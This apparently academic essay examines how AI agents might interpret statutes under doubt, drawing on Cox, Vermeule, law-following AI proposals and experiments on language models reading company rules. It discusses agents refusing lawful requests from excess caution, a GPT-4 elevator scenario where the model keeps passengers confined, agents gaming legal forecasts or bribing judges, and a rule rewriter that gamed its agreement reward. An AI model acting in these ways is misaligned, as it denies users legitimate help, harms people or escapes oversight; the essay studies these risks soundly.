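That may make the agent's problem easier than the judge's. Developers could use a single scale for the harm of a given violation and let the methods disagree only about whether the violation occurred. Doubt about method would then work like doubt about what the law is, with no separate scales to reconcile. But the agent would ignore disagreements about what is at stake, which Cox thinks are common among rival theories.

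### When refusing is an option

A judge has to decide for one side or the other, and either ruling may be wrong. An agent can usually decline a task, and declining is almost always lawful. Under any method of interpretation, for example, the Church of the Holy Trinity could lawfully have gone without a new rector. If an agent cares only about avoiding illegal acts, Cox's first argument against My Favourite Theory implies that it should refuse whenever it has any credence in a method that forbids the act, because acting might be illegal and refusing would not be. Such an agent would refuse many lawful requests.

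To avoid this, the developers have to count a needless refusal as a mistake too. Suppose an agent in 1887 has a credence of .4 in textualism, which forbids arranging the pastor's passage, and .6 in methods that allow it. Booking the passage scores 10 if lawful and 0 if not, so its expected score is 6. Declining scores 10 if the booking would be illegal and something lower if it would be lawful, because the church then loses its pastor for no reason.

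If a needless refusal scores 6, declining gets (.4 × 10) + (.6 × 6) = 7.6 and the agent refuses. If it scores 2, declining gets 5.2 and the agent books the passage. The decision changes at a score of about 3.3. These numbers are illustrative, but any aggregating agent needs something like them, including one deciding whether to log in with a customer's password against the website owner's wishes. No theory of interpretation supplies the score for a needless refusal. The developers have to set it by judging how much a customer's loss matters compared with a breach of the law.

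### Vermeule's case for one cheap method

Adrian Vermeule recommends the opposite response to doubt. In *Judging under Uncertainty* (2006), he argues that judges cannot choose a method of reading statutes from theories of democracy or legislative authority alone, because the best method also depends on how well ordinary judges would use it and how legislatures, agencies and other judges would respond. A judge who cares only about what legislators intended might do better to ignore committee reports if judges often misread them. Vermeule thought the Supreme Court had misread the legislative history in *Holy Trinity*.

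Nobody knows whether judges misread committee reports often enough for this to be true, and Vermeule doubts that research will settle the question soon at a reasonable cost. Searching the legislative history is known to take lawyers and courts time and money, but nobody knows whether it makes their decisions better or worse, so he would have judges ignore it. He would have them follow the text when it is clear and specific, and otherwise defer to the agency that administers the statute. In federal courts, *Loper Bright* has since ruled out deferring to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, but a private user's agent could still adopt the agency's reading as its working assumption.

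Vermeule and Cox mostly discuss different doubts. Vermeule's judges do not know what effects their methods have, while Cox's judge knows the effects but doubts which theory is right. Vermeule thinks people with different theories can accept his conclusion because they are all equally ignorant of the effects. This does not refute Cox, but it suggests that her calculations may seldom be worth the effort. In the software case, a judge would have to estimate nine scores and three credences to gain a tenth of a point. Cox herself says judges would not need such calculations in every case.

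Vermeule's argument changes when software does the reading. An agent can go through a committee transcript in seconds, so the known burden that decided the matter for him almost disappears. But a long record still gives more opportunity for mistakes, as his own criticism of *Holy Trinity* suggests, and the agent has no opponent to catch them. Someone also has to supervise the agent, and while they can compare a reading with a statute's text fairly quickly, to check a weighted verdict they must check every score and credence behind it. For agents, Vermeule's strongest argument is therefore about the effort of review, and it favors a simple method mainly where a person will review the work.

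In his Jotwell review, Jiménez proposes institutions and practices that narrow the set of theories a judge may choose from, a remedy neither side of this dispute relies on. He thinks American law is especially prone to this kind of uncertainty because it lacks such constraints. Oregon's rules on the order of steps are one example. An agent reading an Oregon statute can drop any method that doesn't start with the text and context, which leaves fewer theories to weigh.

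### Reasons a judge cannot give

A judge who follows Cox's advice has a further problem, because she must publish an opinion explaining her decision. In the later article, Cox imagines a Judge Aidos who faces the software case with the same credences and scores. Aidos rules for the defendant and writes that the copying was fair use, but her actual reason is that this ruling had the highest expected rightness. Remarks that are not necessary to a decision are called "dicta," and they do not bind later courts. Cox calls Aidos's actual reasoning "Super-Dicta" because it decides the case but does not bind anyone.

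Aidos might try to be frank about her doubt. Suppose she has a credence of .45 in a theory that requires "not copyrightable," and credences of .30 and .25 in two theories that require fair use. She chooses fair use because it has a 55% chance of being right. But if she writes that the copying was *more likely than not* fair use as a matter of law, she creates a new and easier test for later defendants. None of her three theories permits that ruling, so disclosing her doubt guarantees the error she was trying to avoid.

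A frank opinion might be a tolerable second best if the theories allow for degrees of wrongness, but Cox argues that it will still almost always be irrational or inaccurate. It would also make the law depend on how unsure the judge was when she ruled. Cox concludes that the opinions of a judge who responds rationally to doubt can be transparent or objective, but not both.

Cox shows what readers lose when Aidos hides her reasoning. She gives Aidos a different way of handling doubt, adapted from a proposal by Charles Barzun and Michael Gilbert, in which a court rules against the party that could more easily have avoided the conflict. Aidos decides that this was the plaintiff, which could have licensed its commands on reasonable terms. To discourage such lawsuits as firmly as possible, she rules that the software is not copyrightable. The new approach changes her ruling, but no one reading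 either opinion could tell which approach she used or find a mistake in the opinion.

Most of this argument does not apply to an AI agent acting for a user, because the argument depends on the legal force of a judge's stated reasons. Cox notes that people making ordinary moral choices generally do not have to give reasons and are not bound by the ones they give. An agent's explanation has no legal force either. The agent can record its credences, its scores and a result of 8.1 to 8.0 without changing copyright law, and its supervisor can then see the reasoning that Aidos has to hide. This is an advantage of aggregating in an agent rather than in a court.

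The advantage shrinks if the developers reuse the agent's records as instructions. An entry saying that some kind of copying is "probably fine" can become a rule that the agent may copy whenever copying is probably fine, and a frank opinion by Aidos would have the same effect. An agent may also have to write to a tax office or a regulator for its user. The letter needs a legal ground, and a 55% credence is not one, so the stated reason will again differ from the actual one, although the agent can still tell its supervisor the actual one. If a user is later sued, a log recording a 30% chance that the act was illegal could become evidence against that user, so companies may prefer agents that do not write down their doubts.

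Hidden doubt also affects what an agent can learn from courts. Cox predicts that opinions will usually sound certain even when judges are not, and she thinks this matters for using opinions as data for legal AI. She cites a study by James Macleod, who also ran the survey on Title VII, that found an average of 2.43 expressions of uncertainty per 10,000 words in judicial opinions. The three opinions in *Bostock* all sounded confident, though they gave two different answers. An agent that sets its credences by how confident judges sound will probably be too sure of itself.

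## The law-following AI proposal: judging for oneself or predicting the court

Unlike Cox's judge, an AI agent could avoid weighing the methods by predicting what a court would decide. The law-following AI proposal considers both this option and the simpler one of letting the agent reach its own view of the law.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers future agents that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. People commit many crimes with computers, so such agents could commit them too. An agent that is merely loyal to its user, which the paper calls an "AI henchman," obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt the user. The paper's working version (2025) compares such an agent to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police have no reason to stop him.

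Under the law-following AI proposal, developers would build agents that refuse illegal orders, and the law would require this in high-stakes settings, above all in government. A human official who receives an unlawful order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but neither would restrain an AI agent built to obey even illegal orders.

The law would have to change as well, because it now imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI agents to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. He and his co-authors would give agents legal duties without rights. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe an approach that needs no new legislation, in which agents follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing.

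The proposal does not require perfect obedience. It gives much more weight to murder than to jaywalking, and it would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

The law-following AI proposal favors law over moral principles as a constraint on agents partly because legal disagreements can be resolved. When people dispute what a statute requires, a court can give an authoritative answer, and no institution does that for ethics. But an agent usually has to act before any court has answered, so the advantage depends on how the agent reads the statute in the meantime.

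### The agent's own judgment

O'Keefe and colleagues close the article with a research agenda, in which they ask how an agent should decide whether an act is likely to be illegal. They want an answer that outsiders can check. A capable agent can produce a legal argument for almost anything its user wants, so a supervisor needs a way to tell a good-faith reading from a rationalization.

The agent could work through the statutes and precedents itself and act on its conclusion. *Law-Following AI* warns that the agent would sometimes reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, some scholars have argued that the Constitution gives Congress no power to make paper money legal tender, though the Supreme Court held otherwise in the nineteenth century. A professor can defend that view in an article without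 harming anyone, but a payments agent that acted on it for a million customers might treat their settled debts as unpaid.

People may also object to an agent's reading even when it is sound. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on AI and contract interpretation, citizens regard a legal interpretation as legitimate only if it comes from human judgment.

This option also leaves the choice of method open, because the agent needs a theory of interpretation to reach its own judgment and the article doesn't recommend one. At least forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. In their report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask, "Should an LFAI be a textualist or a purposivist?" They answer only that someone will have to make that design decision explicitly.

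### Holmes's bad man and his critics

The agent could instead act on its prediction of how a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing because it ties the agent to judges, who already have the authority to settle legal disputes. Most American lawyers think judges' interpretations deserve respect even from people who aren't bound by a judgment, though some constitutional scholars deny that courts have final authority over interpretation.

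The idea of law as prediction goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court. In an 1897 lecture, "The Path of the Law," he called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a person suffer for doing or failing to do certain things. He invited his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to stay out of prison.

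In 1961, H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known criticism of the view that law is a prediction of what courts will do. He argued that a judge asks what the law is to find a reason for ruling one way, so she cannot be asking for a forecast of her own ruling. He compared courts to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's decision is final, but the scorer is trying to apply a scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, it would be a different game.

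O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the prediction theory may be wrong about the nature of law and still be a justified way to act under legal uncertainty. This is a good reply for an agent, which can predict how a court will rule without treating the prediction as the law. It would be a poor reply for a judge, and the method works only while judges decide cases by some means other than prediction.

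A law-following agent also has to predict something different from what the bad man predicts. The bad man wants to know whether he will be punished, so, like a henchman, he discounts the risk if the police are unlikely to catch him. The agent should ask how a court would rule if the case came before it and the judge knew what had happened.

### Questions no court will hear

O'Keefe and colleagues note that many legal rules bind the executive branch but are unlikely to come before a court in a form it can decide. For example, courts have usually declined to rule on whether a president needed Congress's approval before sending troops into combat. An agent could still try to predict how a court would rule if it took such a case, but it would have few decisions to learn from.

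On such questions, the most useful written opinions often come from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that usually exercises the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. An agent that predicted this office's opinions and followed them would be getting its interpretation of the law from the government it was meant to restrain. The proposal leaves open, as a separate question, whether a statute could require agents in the executive branch to refuse an interpretation the president had adopted.

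This limit is more damaging than *Law-Following AI* suggests by listing it among practical difficulties. The paper presents the case for its proposal as strongest in government, but that is also where a court's answer will most often be missing. When it is missing, the agent has to rely on its own judgment, and so on some method of interpretation.

### The agent's power over the court

A capable agent might also change the ruling it is predicting. It could bribe or intimidate a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury, or persuade the president to pardon it. If its prediction included these possibilities, it could conclude that almost any act was lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that such means may affect the outcome of a case but not whether the conduct is legal.

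The law-following AI proposal would limit what an agent may consider when it predicts a court's ruling, using the "Erie guess" as a model. The name comes from the 1938 case that made federal courts apply state law to questions of state law. When the state's decisions don't settle such a question, the federal court predicts how the state's highest court would rule. No one thinks the federal judge may include every influence on that court in the prediction. In an example from Stephen Sachs, who wrote *The Law of Interpretation* with William Baude, a federal judge who knows that the state court's swing justice takes bribes must still predict an honest ruling.

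The pardon is the most interesting item on the list because asking for one is legal, so a rule against counting crimes would not exclude it. A pardon removes the punishment, so on Holmes's definition the person would have had no legal duty, though most people would say that he broke the law and escaped the consequences. The constraint therefore departs from Holmes's theory where the theory seems least plausible, and requires deciding which influences on a court are legal reasons.

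The methods of interpretation disagree about which influences on a court are legitimate. If changed social attitudes led a court to extend Title VII to gay workers, a dynamic interpreter would accept them as a legitimate reason for the ruling, so an agent could properly include them in a forecast. A textualist would see them as a distortion, though a much less corrupt one than a bribe. Developers could avoid the dispute by having the agent exclude only dishonesty, pressure and escape from punishment from its forecast. The agent would then include a judge's policy views simply because judges have them.

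### From the right method to the likely judge

Under that rule, the agent predicts the decision by asking how many of the judges who might hear the case follow each theory and what each group would decide. It no longer has to ask which theory is correct.

With invented numbers for Warren's contract, the agent might estimate a 30% chance that the judge keeps strictly to the text and a 70% chance that the judge also considers purpose and congressional intent. It might also estimate that the first kind of judge would rule against the church 95% of the time and the second kind 20% of the time. The risk that a court would find the contract illegal is then (.30 × .95) + (.70 × .20), or 42.5%.

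The arithmetic resembles an aggregating rule, but the weights describe judges instead of the agent's confidence in each theory, so an agent certain of textualism would arrive at the same 42.5% as one certain of purposivism. The agent also doesn't need to compare the theories on a common scale, because it uses each one only to predict a ruling. Developers can check the forecasts too. Across many cases that the agent rated at about 40%, courts should find illegality in about 40%. That gives supervisors some of the protection against rationalization that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted, although litigated disputes are unusual, and accuracy on them may not carry over to everyday tasks.

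The agent might even forecast rulings well without any view of interpretation, by learning which facts go with which outcomes, but it would then have trouble explaining its forecasts. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and his co-authors call predicting judgments a crucial task for law-following AI but "not the whole picture," because the legal system relies on explanations. One technique they describe sets out a legal argument as a graph that links each step to the next and to its source of law. Researchers have applied it to trade secrets and the ownership of wild animals. The agent could supply such a graph for each side with a forecast of 42.5%, which would give a user more information than the number alone.

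### Split panels

The first difficulty in predicting a court's ruling is deciding which court to predict. In an Erie guess, a federal judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule, and that court usually sits as one body. A user's federal case is more likely to end before a three-judge appeals panel than before the U.S. Supreme Court.

An agent that predicts how a panel will rule needs a threshold for acceptable risk, and no court supplies one. If three judges on a twelve-judge court would find the user's act illegal, they would form a majority on 28 of the 220 possible three-judge panels, a risk of about 13%. If only two would, they would form a majority on 10 panels, a risk of under 5%. An agent that tolerates a 10% risk would refuse in the first case and act in the second, although only one judge's view differs.

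An agent that acts whenever the risk is below 50% will always do what most of the court's judges would approve, so the minority's readings will have no effect on it even when they would win a third of the time. This hardly matters for a parking rule, but under a criminal statute, an agent that accepted a one-in-three risk for every customer would help many people do things that their panels would judge to be crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the permitted risk should probably not be zero for every law, but leave the figure open. It would be sensible to set it according to the harm the law guards against and what the user stands to lose.

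### A court about to change its mind

An agent also has to decide whether to predict today's court or the one that will eventually hear the case. By late 2019, the federal appeals court covering Georgia had ruled against Gerald Bostock, and the Supreme Court had agreed to review the decision. An agent helping a Georgia employer could have predicted with near certainty that the local federal courts would allow a dismissal like his, but the Supreme Court's ruling was much harder to predict. Judicial rulings normally apply to earlier conduct, so an employer who relied on the prediction about local courts could have lost under a decision issued months later.

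In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), the Supreme Court told lower courts to follow a precedent that directly controls a case, even if later decisions have weakened its reasoning, and to leave overruling to the justices. This rule keeps order among courts, but an agent does not decide cases, and its user will bear the loss if the Court overrules the precedent. The agent therefore has good reason to consider whether the Court will do so.

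The agent should probably act on a predicted change in the law more readily when the change would forbid an act than when it would allow one. If a court now allows an act but seems likely to forbid it, the agent can warn the user or decline. But an agent that goes ahead with a forbidden act because a court seems likely to allow it is breaking current law on a guess. Holmes's theory doesn't distinguish the two cases, since only the eventual judgment counts.

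This kind of caution has a drawback, because it can keep disputed questions out of court. The Supreme Court could rule on Warren's contract only because the church had signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never contest "entrenched interpretations" could create worse problems than those that sometimes do. An agent could reduce this drawback by helping its user challenge a precedent in court before acting, where the law allows this.

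### When the better argument is expected to lose

In 2015, an agent that followed the appeals courts would have prepared a dismissal like Bostock's, and it would have correctly predicted how those courts would rule. It would have refused if it had instead read Title VII as Gorsuch later did, though that reading was still unorthodox.

This example shows how an agent that follows only the forecast can help with something illegal even when the forecast is accurate, because on Hart's view judges can be wrong about the law. It does not show that agents should trust their own readings. Most readings that every appeals court rejects probably stay rejected, and the employees won in 2020 after lawyers on both sides had argued the point.

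The consequences of following the forecast depend on how it differs from the agent's own reading. If the agent thinks the law permits an act but expects a court to forbid it, the user loses an opportunity, though the agent can explain the argument in case the user wants to litigate. If the agent thinks the law forbids an act but expects a court to allow it, following the forecast may harm someone else, such as a dismissed worker. Telling the user about the argument does little to protect the worker, because the user wants the dismissal. For serious harms to third parties, the agent should therefore at least be able to delay the act on its own judgment until a person has reviewed it.

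### Letter, spirit and loopholes

Other writers on law-following AI have mostly treated interpretive method as a choice for developers. Kolt and colleagues use the term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They list interpretive method among five decisions a developer must make, along with others such as jurisdiction and which areas of law to cover. They put textualism, originalism and formalism in one group and purposivism and intentionalism in another, and do not include predicting how a court would rule. They deliberately avoid settling the disputes between legal theories.

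They also want to apply methods of legal interpretation to the rules that companies write for their AI systems, such as an instruction to "respect privacy." If asked to identify the owner of an anonymous account, a system with that instruction could look at similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) tests the use of canons on rules of this kind. There is usually no court to predict for company rules, so the developer has to choose a method or leave the system without one.

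Hernandez Delgado, in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), argues that following either the letter or the spirit of the law fails for AI. An agent that optimizes for the letter will find an act that satisfies the wording but defeats the law's function. An agent that follows the spirit has to infer the values behind the rule. This brings back the problem of deciding what values an AI system should have, which O'Keefe and his co-authors hoped to avoid by relying on law.

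The second half of her argument is too strong. A judge who asks what problem Congress was addressing in 1885 works from titles, committee reports and earlier statutes, and the judge's own values matter less than they would if the question were what was right. Her argument applies better to purposes as broad as equality in *P v S*.

Predicting the court's ruling partly avoids the dilemma, because an agent that finds a loophole has to ask whether a judge would accept it, and judges often reject readings that make a law pointless. But an agent could also game the prediction by writing a contract or choosing a court to get a favorable forecast, without changing what the user is really doing. The constraint on bribery and hidden evidence doesn't cover these maneuvers, which are lawful and which human lawyers use every day. Kolt and colleagues suggest that systems might need what Hart called the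 internal point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard for conduct rather than only trying to avoid sanctions. How developers would train an agent to have this view, or recognize whether it does, is an open problem.

### One reading in every agent

When people read statutes for themselves, they make different mistakes. If 1,000 landlords each have a 10% chance of misreading a new rule, and their errors are independent, about 100 will get it wrong. If they all use the same agent, with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 90% chance that none will get it wrong and a 10% chance that all 1,000 will. The average number of misreadings is the same, but the shared agent can cause a mass violation all at once.

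When landlords decide independently, some will act on each reading of a rule, and a tenant who objects can bring the question to court. If every landlord's AI agent takes the cautious reading, no landlord does anything a tenant could challenge, so the dispute may never arise and the rule may stay stricter than a court would have made it.

Strict compliance also affects which method works well. Legislators often write rules more broadly than they expect anyone to enforce them. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and his co-authors discuss research on what would happen if regulators moved from selective to automated monitoring of European data protection law. Rules that officials rarely enforce could start to have effects that legislators never intended. Reading a broad statute literally does little damage while police use their discretion, but if millions of agents strictly followed a literal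 reading of a ban on vehicles in the park, they could keep out every stroller.

Court-tracking shifts some control over the interpretation that agents share from developers to judges. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single federal trial judge's ruling changing how every law-following agent interprets a law. The judge's personal legal philosophy, and any mistake in the ruling, would then affect many people besides the parties to the case. People with a stake in what agents do would also put more pressure on the courts, even if every judge acted in good faith.

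The law-following AI proposal calls for panels of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, to be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because the decisions need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

A panel reduces the influence of outliers. If 20% of trial judges hold an unusual view, one randomly chosen judge will hold it 20% of the time, but at least two of three will hold it only 10.4% of the time. Random selection also stops a plaintiff from choosing a sympathetic judge by filing in a town where that judge hears every case. A panel does not correct a mistake most judges share. A view held by 60% of them would prevail on about 65% of panels, and the agents would then apply that view everywhere until a higher court intervened.

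Agents may also come to influence the judges they predict. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that legal doctrine could become "increasingly centralized and brittle," and easily changed by AI agents that help to write and interpret it. A well-meant proposal in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) could contribute to this. It would limit judges' discretion by using a model, built on publicly agreed principles, to check whether their decisions are plausible. If that model had learned plausibility from past rulings, it would make a ruling like Gorsuch's in *Bostock* look suspect. Agents that learned from the same rulings would discourage users from doing anything that might bring such a case before a judge.

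## Experiments on whether a language model can hold to an interpretive method

All three policies assume that an agent can read a statute by a given method, even if only to predict a judge's ruling or to weigh that method against others. Today's agents run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of writing to produce text. Researchers have begun to test whether these models favor a method by default, whether their answers change when someone names a different one, and whether they then read the statute as that method's supporters would.

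### Five models and the same 5,000 conversations

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Luxi He and colleagues, reports the most direct experiments, which used company rules instead of statutes. The researchers reworded 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its model Claude as commands, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They also drew 5,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Five freely available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged, yes or no, whether the chatbot's reply complied with the rule.

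The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the panel answers yes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. With five models, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. Each rule's score is its average entropy over all the conversations.

They first tried all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations without naming any method. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The panel divided most often, in 94% of conversations, over a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment. It divided in 21% of conversations over a rule about respecting freedom of thought and religion.

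Much of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies. If someone asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet, the reply will not recognize a right to equality. A literal reader could say this violates a rule requiring responses to recognize that right, but someone reading for the rule's purpose would not. This is like asking whether a truck on a pedestal breaks a rule against vehicles in the park.

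### What naming a method changes

He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and tested twelve instructions for reading them, giving all five models the same instruction each time. "Narrow," their version of textualism, tells a model to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at any broader intention. "Broad," their version of purposivism, tells it to serve the purpose of the principle even if that means departing from the literal text. The other ten come from canons in Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law*, such as the rule against surplusage.

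The table gives the average entropy for each rule. The last row, which is not in the paper, averages the five rules.

| Rule (shortened) | No method named | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
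| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Telling every model to be a textualist reduced disagreement by about 13%, and telling every model to be a purposivist reduced it by about 12%. The last column shows a larger reduction, about 29%, but that figure uses the best instruction for each rule, chosen after the results were in. The best instruction was a canon that treats a list as complete for the equality rule, and a canon about reading the parts of a text in harmony for the rule on caution. To get the larger reduction, a developer would have to know in advance which canon suits which rule.

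The models still disagreed often under the Narrow instruction. A panel of five can score at most 0.97 on any conversation, so an average of 0.58 means that at least one model dissented in 60% or more of the conversations. These were the five most disputed rules, so the figure would be lower for ordinary ones, but the disagreement resembles the split among textualists in *Bostock*.

A shared method can also create disagreement where models had agreed. He and colleagues compared the disagreement an instruction removed where the models had been divided with the disagreement it added where they had been unanimous. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only the canon against surplusage removed more than it added by this measure. The averages in the table still fall for that rule because the models had been unanimous in so few conversations before the instruction.

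In an appendix, the researchers report how much the answers of a single model, Qwen2.5, varied when they gave it the different instructions in turn. Its answers on the equality rule hardly varied, with an entropy below 0.03, although the five models had disagreed about that rule more than about any other. For this rule, at least, the choice of model mattered much more than the method in Qwen2.5's instructions. Two companies could therefore both commit their agents to purposivism and still sell agents that read the same rule differently.

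### Rewriting the rule instead

The researchers' other remedy, which they call rule refinement, changes the rule rather than its reader. They compare it to an agency or a legislature clarifying a vague law. One model proposes new wordings for a rule. A second model judges conversations under each wording twelve times, once for each method or canon, and the wording that produces the least disagreement is chosen.

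They tried two ways of producing the new wordings. In the first, they showed the rewriting model a few hard conversations and asked for ten candidates per round, for up to ten rounds. In the second, they trained the rewriting model with a reward based four-fifths on agreement among the twelve readings and one-fifth on closeness to the original wording.

On the 5,000 test conversations, the best revisions cut average entropy for five rules from about 0.34 to 0.04. This result cannot be compared directly with the 13% above, because the earlier test used different rules and five models, while this one used a single model reading in twelve ways.

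Such gains can come from changing what a rule requires. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revised version says only that replies must not promote or condone them. A reply about a spreadsheet plainly complies with the revised rule, but whether it complies with the original is debatable, so entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Replacing a duty to speak up with a duty not to do harm may be sensible policy, but the change came from a search for agreement.

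He and colleagues asked seven people whether the revisions had changed the meaning of the rules. The readers mostly accepted the trained model's revisions but rejected several from the first approach. That approach had turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme." Readers could easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the revision had changed the rule's meaning.

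An agent can't rewrite a statute, so rule refinement doesn't help it interpret one. Refinement could help the people who write an agent's company rules, and legislators could run a draft bill through such a panel to find the phrases that readers will dispute.

### Agreement and correctness

The researchers acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. Consistency also doesn't show that a shared reading is correct by any other standard, since five models that misread a tax provision in the same way would still get the best possible score of 0.

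In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 Thai bar exam essays. Where the grading regulation settled both parts of a grade, people and models agreed. Where it gave no rule, the examiners disagreed about how to grade an answer that lacked the decisive citation. Two treated the omission as a flaw within a grade band, and the third thought it moved the answer into a lower band. Both readings were coherent, but 22 of the 26 models graded in line with the first or close to it, and only one came close to the second.

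Developers might use He and colleagues' measure to decide when an agent should consult a person. The agent could put a statute to several models under several methods and stop for advice when they disagree. A panel could be better than one model at this, since a single reader tends to find a text plain, as in *Bostock*. The agent would not need all twelve instructions, since three or four accounted for nearly all the variation that He and colleagues found in Qwen2.5. The Thai result comes from only three examiners and a handful of disputed items, but it suggests that the models would sometimes agree when human lawyers were evenly matched. The check would therefore be better at finding disputes than at showing there are none.

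The Thai researchers point out that a developer who chooses a model by how often it agrees with a group of human experts will tend to build in the majority's reading. That suits court-tracking, where the agent usually needs the majority's reading, but it is harder to justify for an agent that is supposed to give weight to a minority view.

### A default leaning

To find out how the models read rules when nobody names a method, He and colleagues looked only at conversations where the Narrow and Broad instructions led a model to opposite answers, and checked which answer matched the one the model gave with no instruction. All five models favored the broad reading on average, though by different amounts. The preference also varied by rule: most of the models read a rule about avoiding racism, sexism and other harm narrowly, but on a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, the answers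 given without instruction always matched the broad reading.

An agent given no instruction about method therefore still tends toward one, and developers who don't specify a method have in effect accepted that tendency. But this is weak evidence that models would read statutes as purposivists. The company rules state broad goals and define no terms, so they give a textualist little to work with. Models might lean differently when reading a statute with definitions, exceptions and cross-references.

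The same paper includes an example of GPT-4 reading a rule broadly. He and colleagues told it to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 judged the virus worse than confinement, so it closed the doors and kept them closed even after sixteen hours had passed in the story and one of the passengers was crying.

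Two models can also have opposite tendencies on the same question. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden 2025) reports how GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered when asked whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes, would allow the governor of Colorado to stay in someone's house without permission. One model read "soldier" literally and the other did not, so they reached opposite conclusions, each with a persuasive explanation. A user who saw only one answer would not have known that the model had chosen between text and principle.

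Other experiments have found that models rule formalistically, which seems to contradict the broad lean. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025) repeated an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the materials made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way in the earlier experiment, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, and none worked.

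The two findings are compatible because they concern different choices. Whether a judge reads a statute for its text or its purpose does not determine whether a sympathetic defendant will sway that judge. Posner and Saran tested whether a model would set the law aside for the sake of a party, not how it would read an unclear law, so their word "formalist" doesn't mean that GPT-4o was a textualist.

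### Law or justice, but not both

Models change their answers when given a different approach. In He and colleagues' experiment, the Narrow and Broad instructions each reversed many of the answers that models had given without instruction, and Gemma 2 was among the models that changed most readily.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir 2026), the largest experiment of this kind, collected about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases in which a legal rule pointed one way and fairness the other. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the cases, as did laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasons, and models told to do justice disregarded the legal rules. The human participants balanced law and justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made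 little difference to the models.

This degree of obedience helps a developer who wants to commit an agent to a method, but a model that drops one consideration entirely when told to favor the other may apply a cruder method than any judge does. Textualists make room for obvious drafting errors, and purposivists accept that a text sets limits.

Katz and Zamir's results also bear on court-tracking. When asked to predict what judges would decide, as a court-tracking agent must, the models were somewhat less formalistic than when deciding for themselves, but still far more rigid than people. If that holds for statutes, such an agent will underestimate how often judges soften a rule. It would then refuse some things a court would have allowed, and allow others where the strict reading favored its user but a judge would have looked for a way around it. Checking its forecasts against actual rulings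 should reveal the bias.

### Answers that change for other reasons

Several groups have found that models change their answers for reasons that no theory of interpretation recognizes. If a model's answer would also have changed with the formatting of the prompt, then a different answer under a different method is only weak evidence that the model is following the method.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned real cases into 500 hard questions, each with the facts, two parties and the competing arguments, and put the identical question to a model several times. Leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) sometimes named one party as the winner and sometimes the other, even at the setting that makes their output as predictable as possible. This result and Katz and Zamir's finding that models vary much less than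 people do can both be true, since people vary a great deal and the 500 questions were chosen to be hard.

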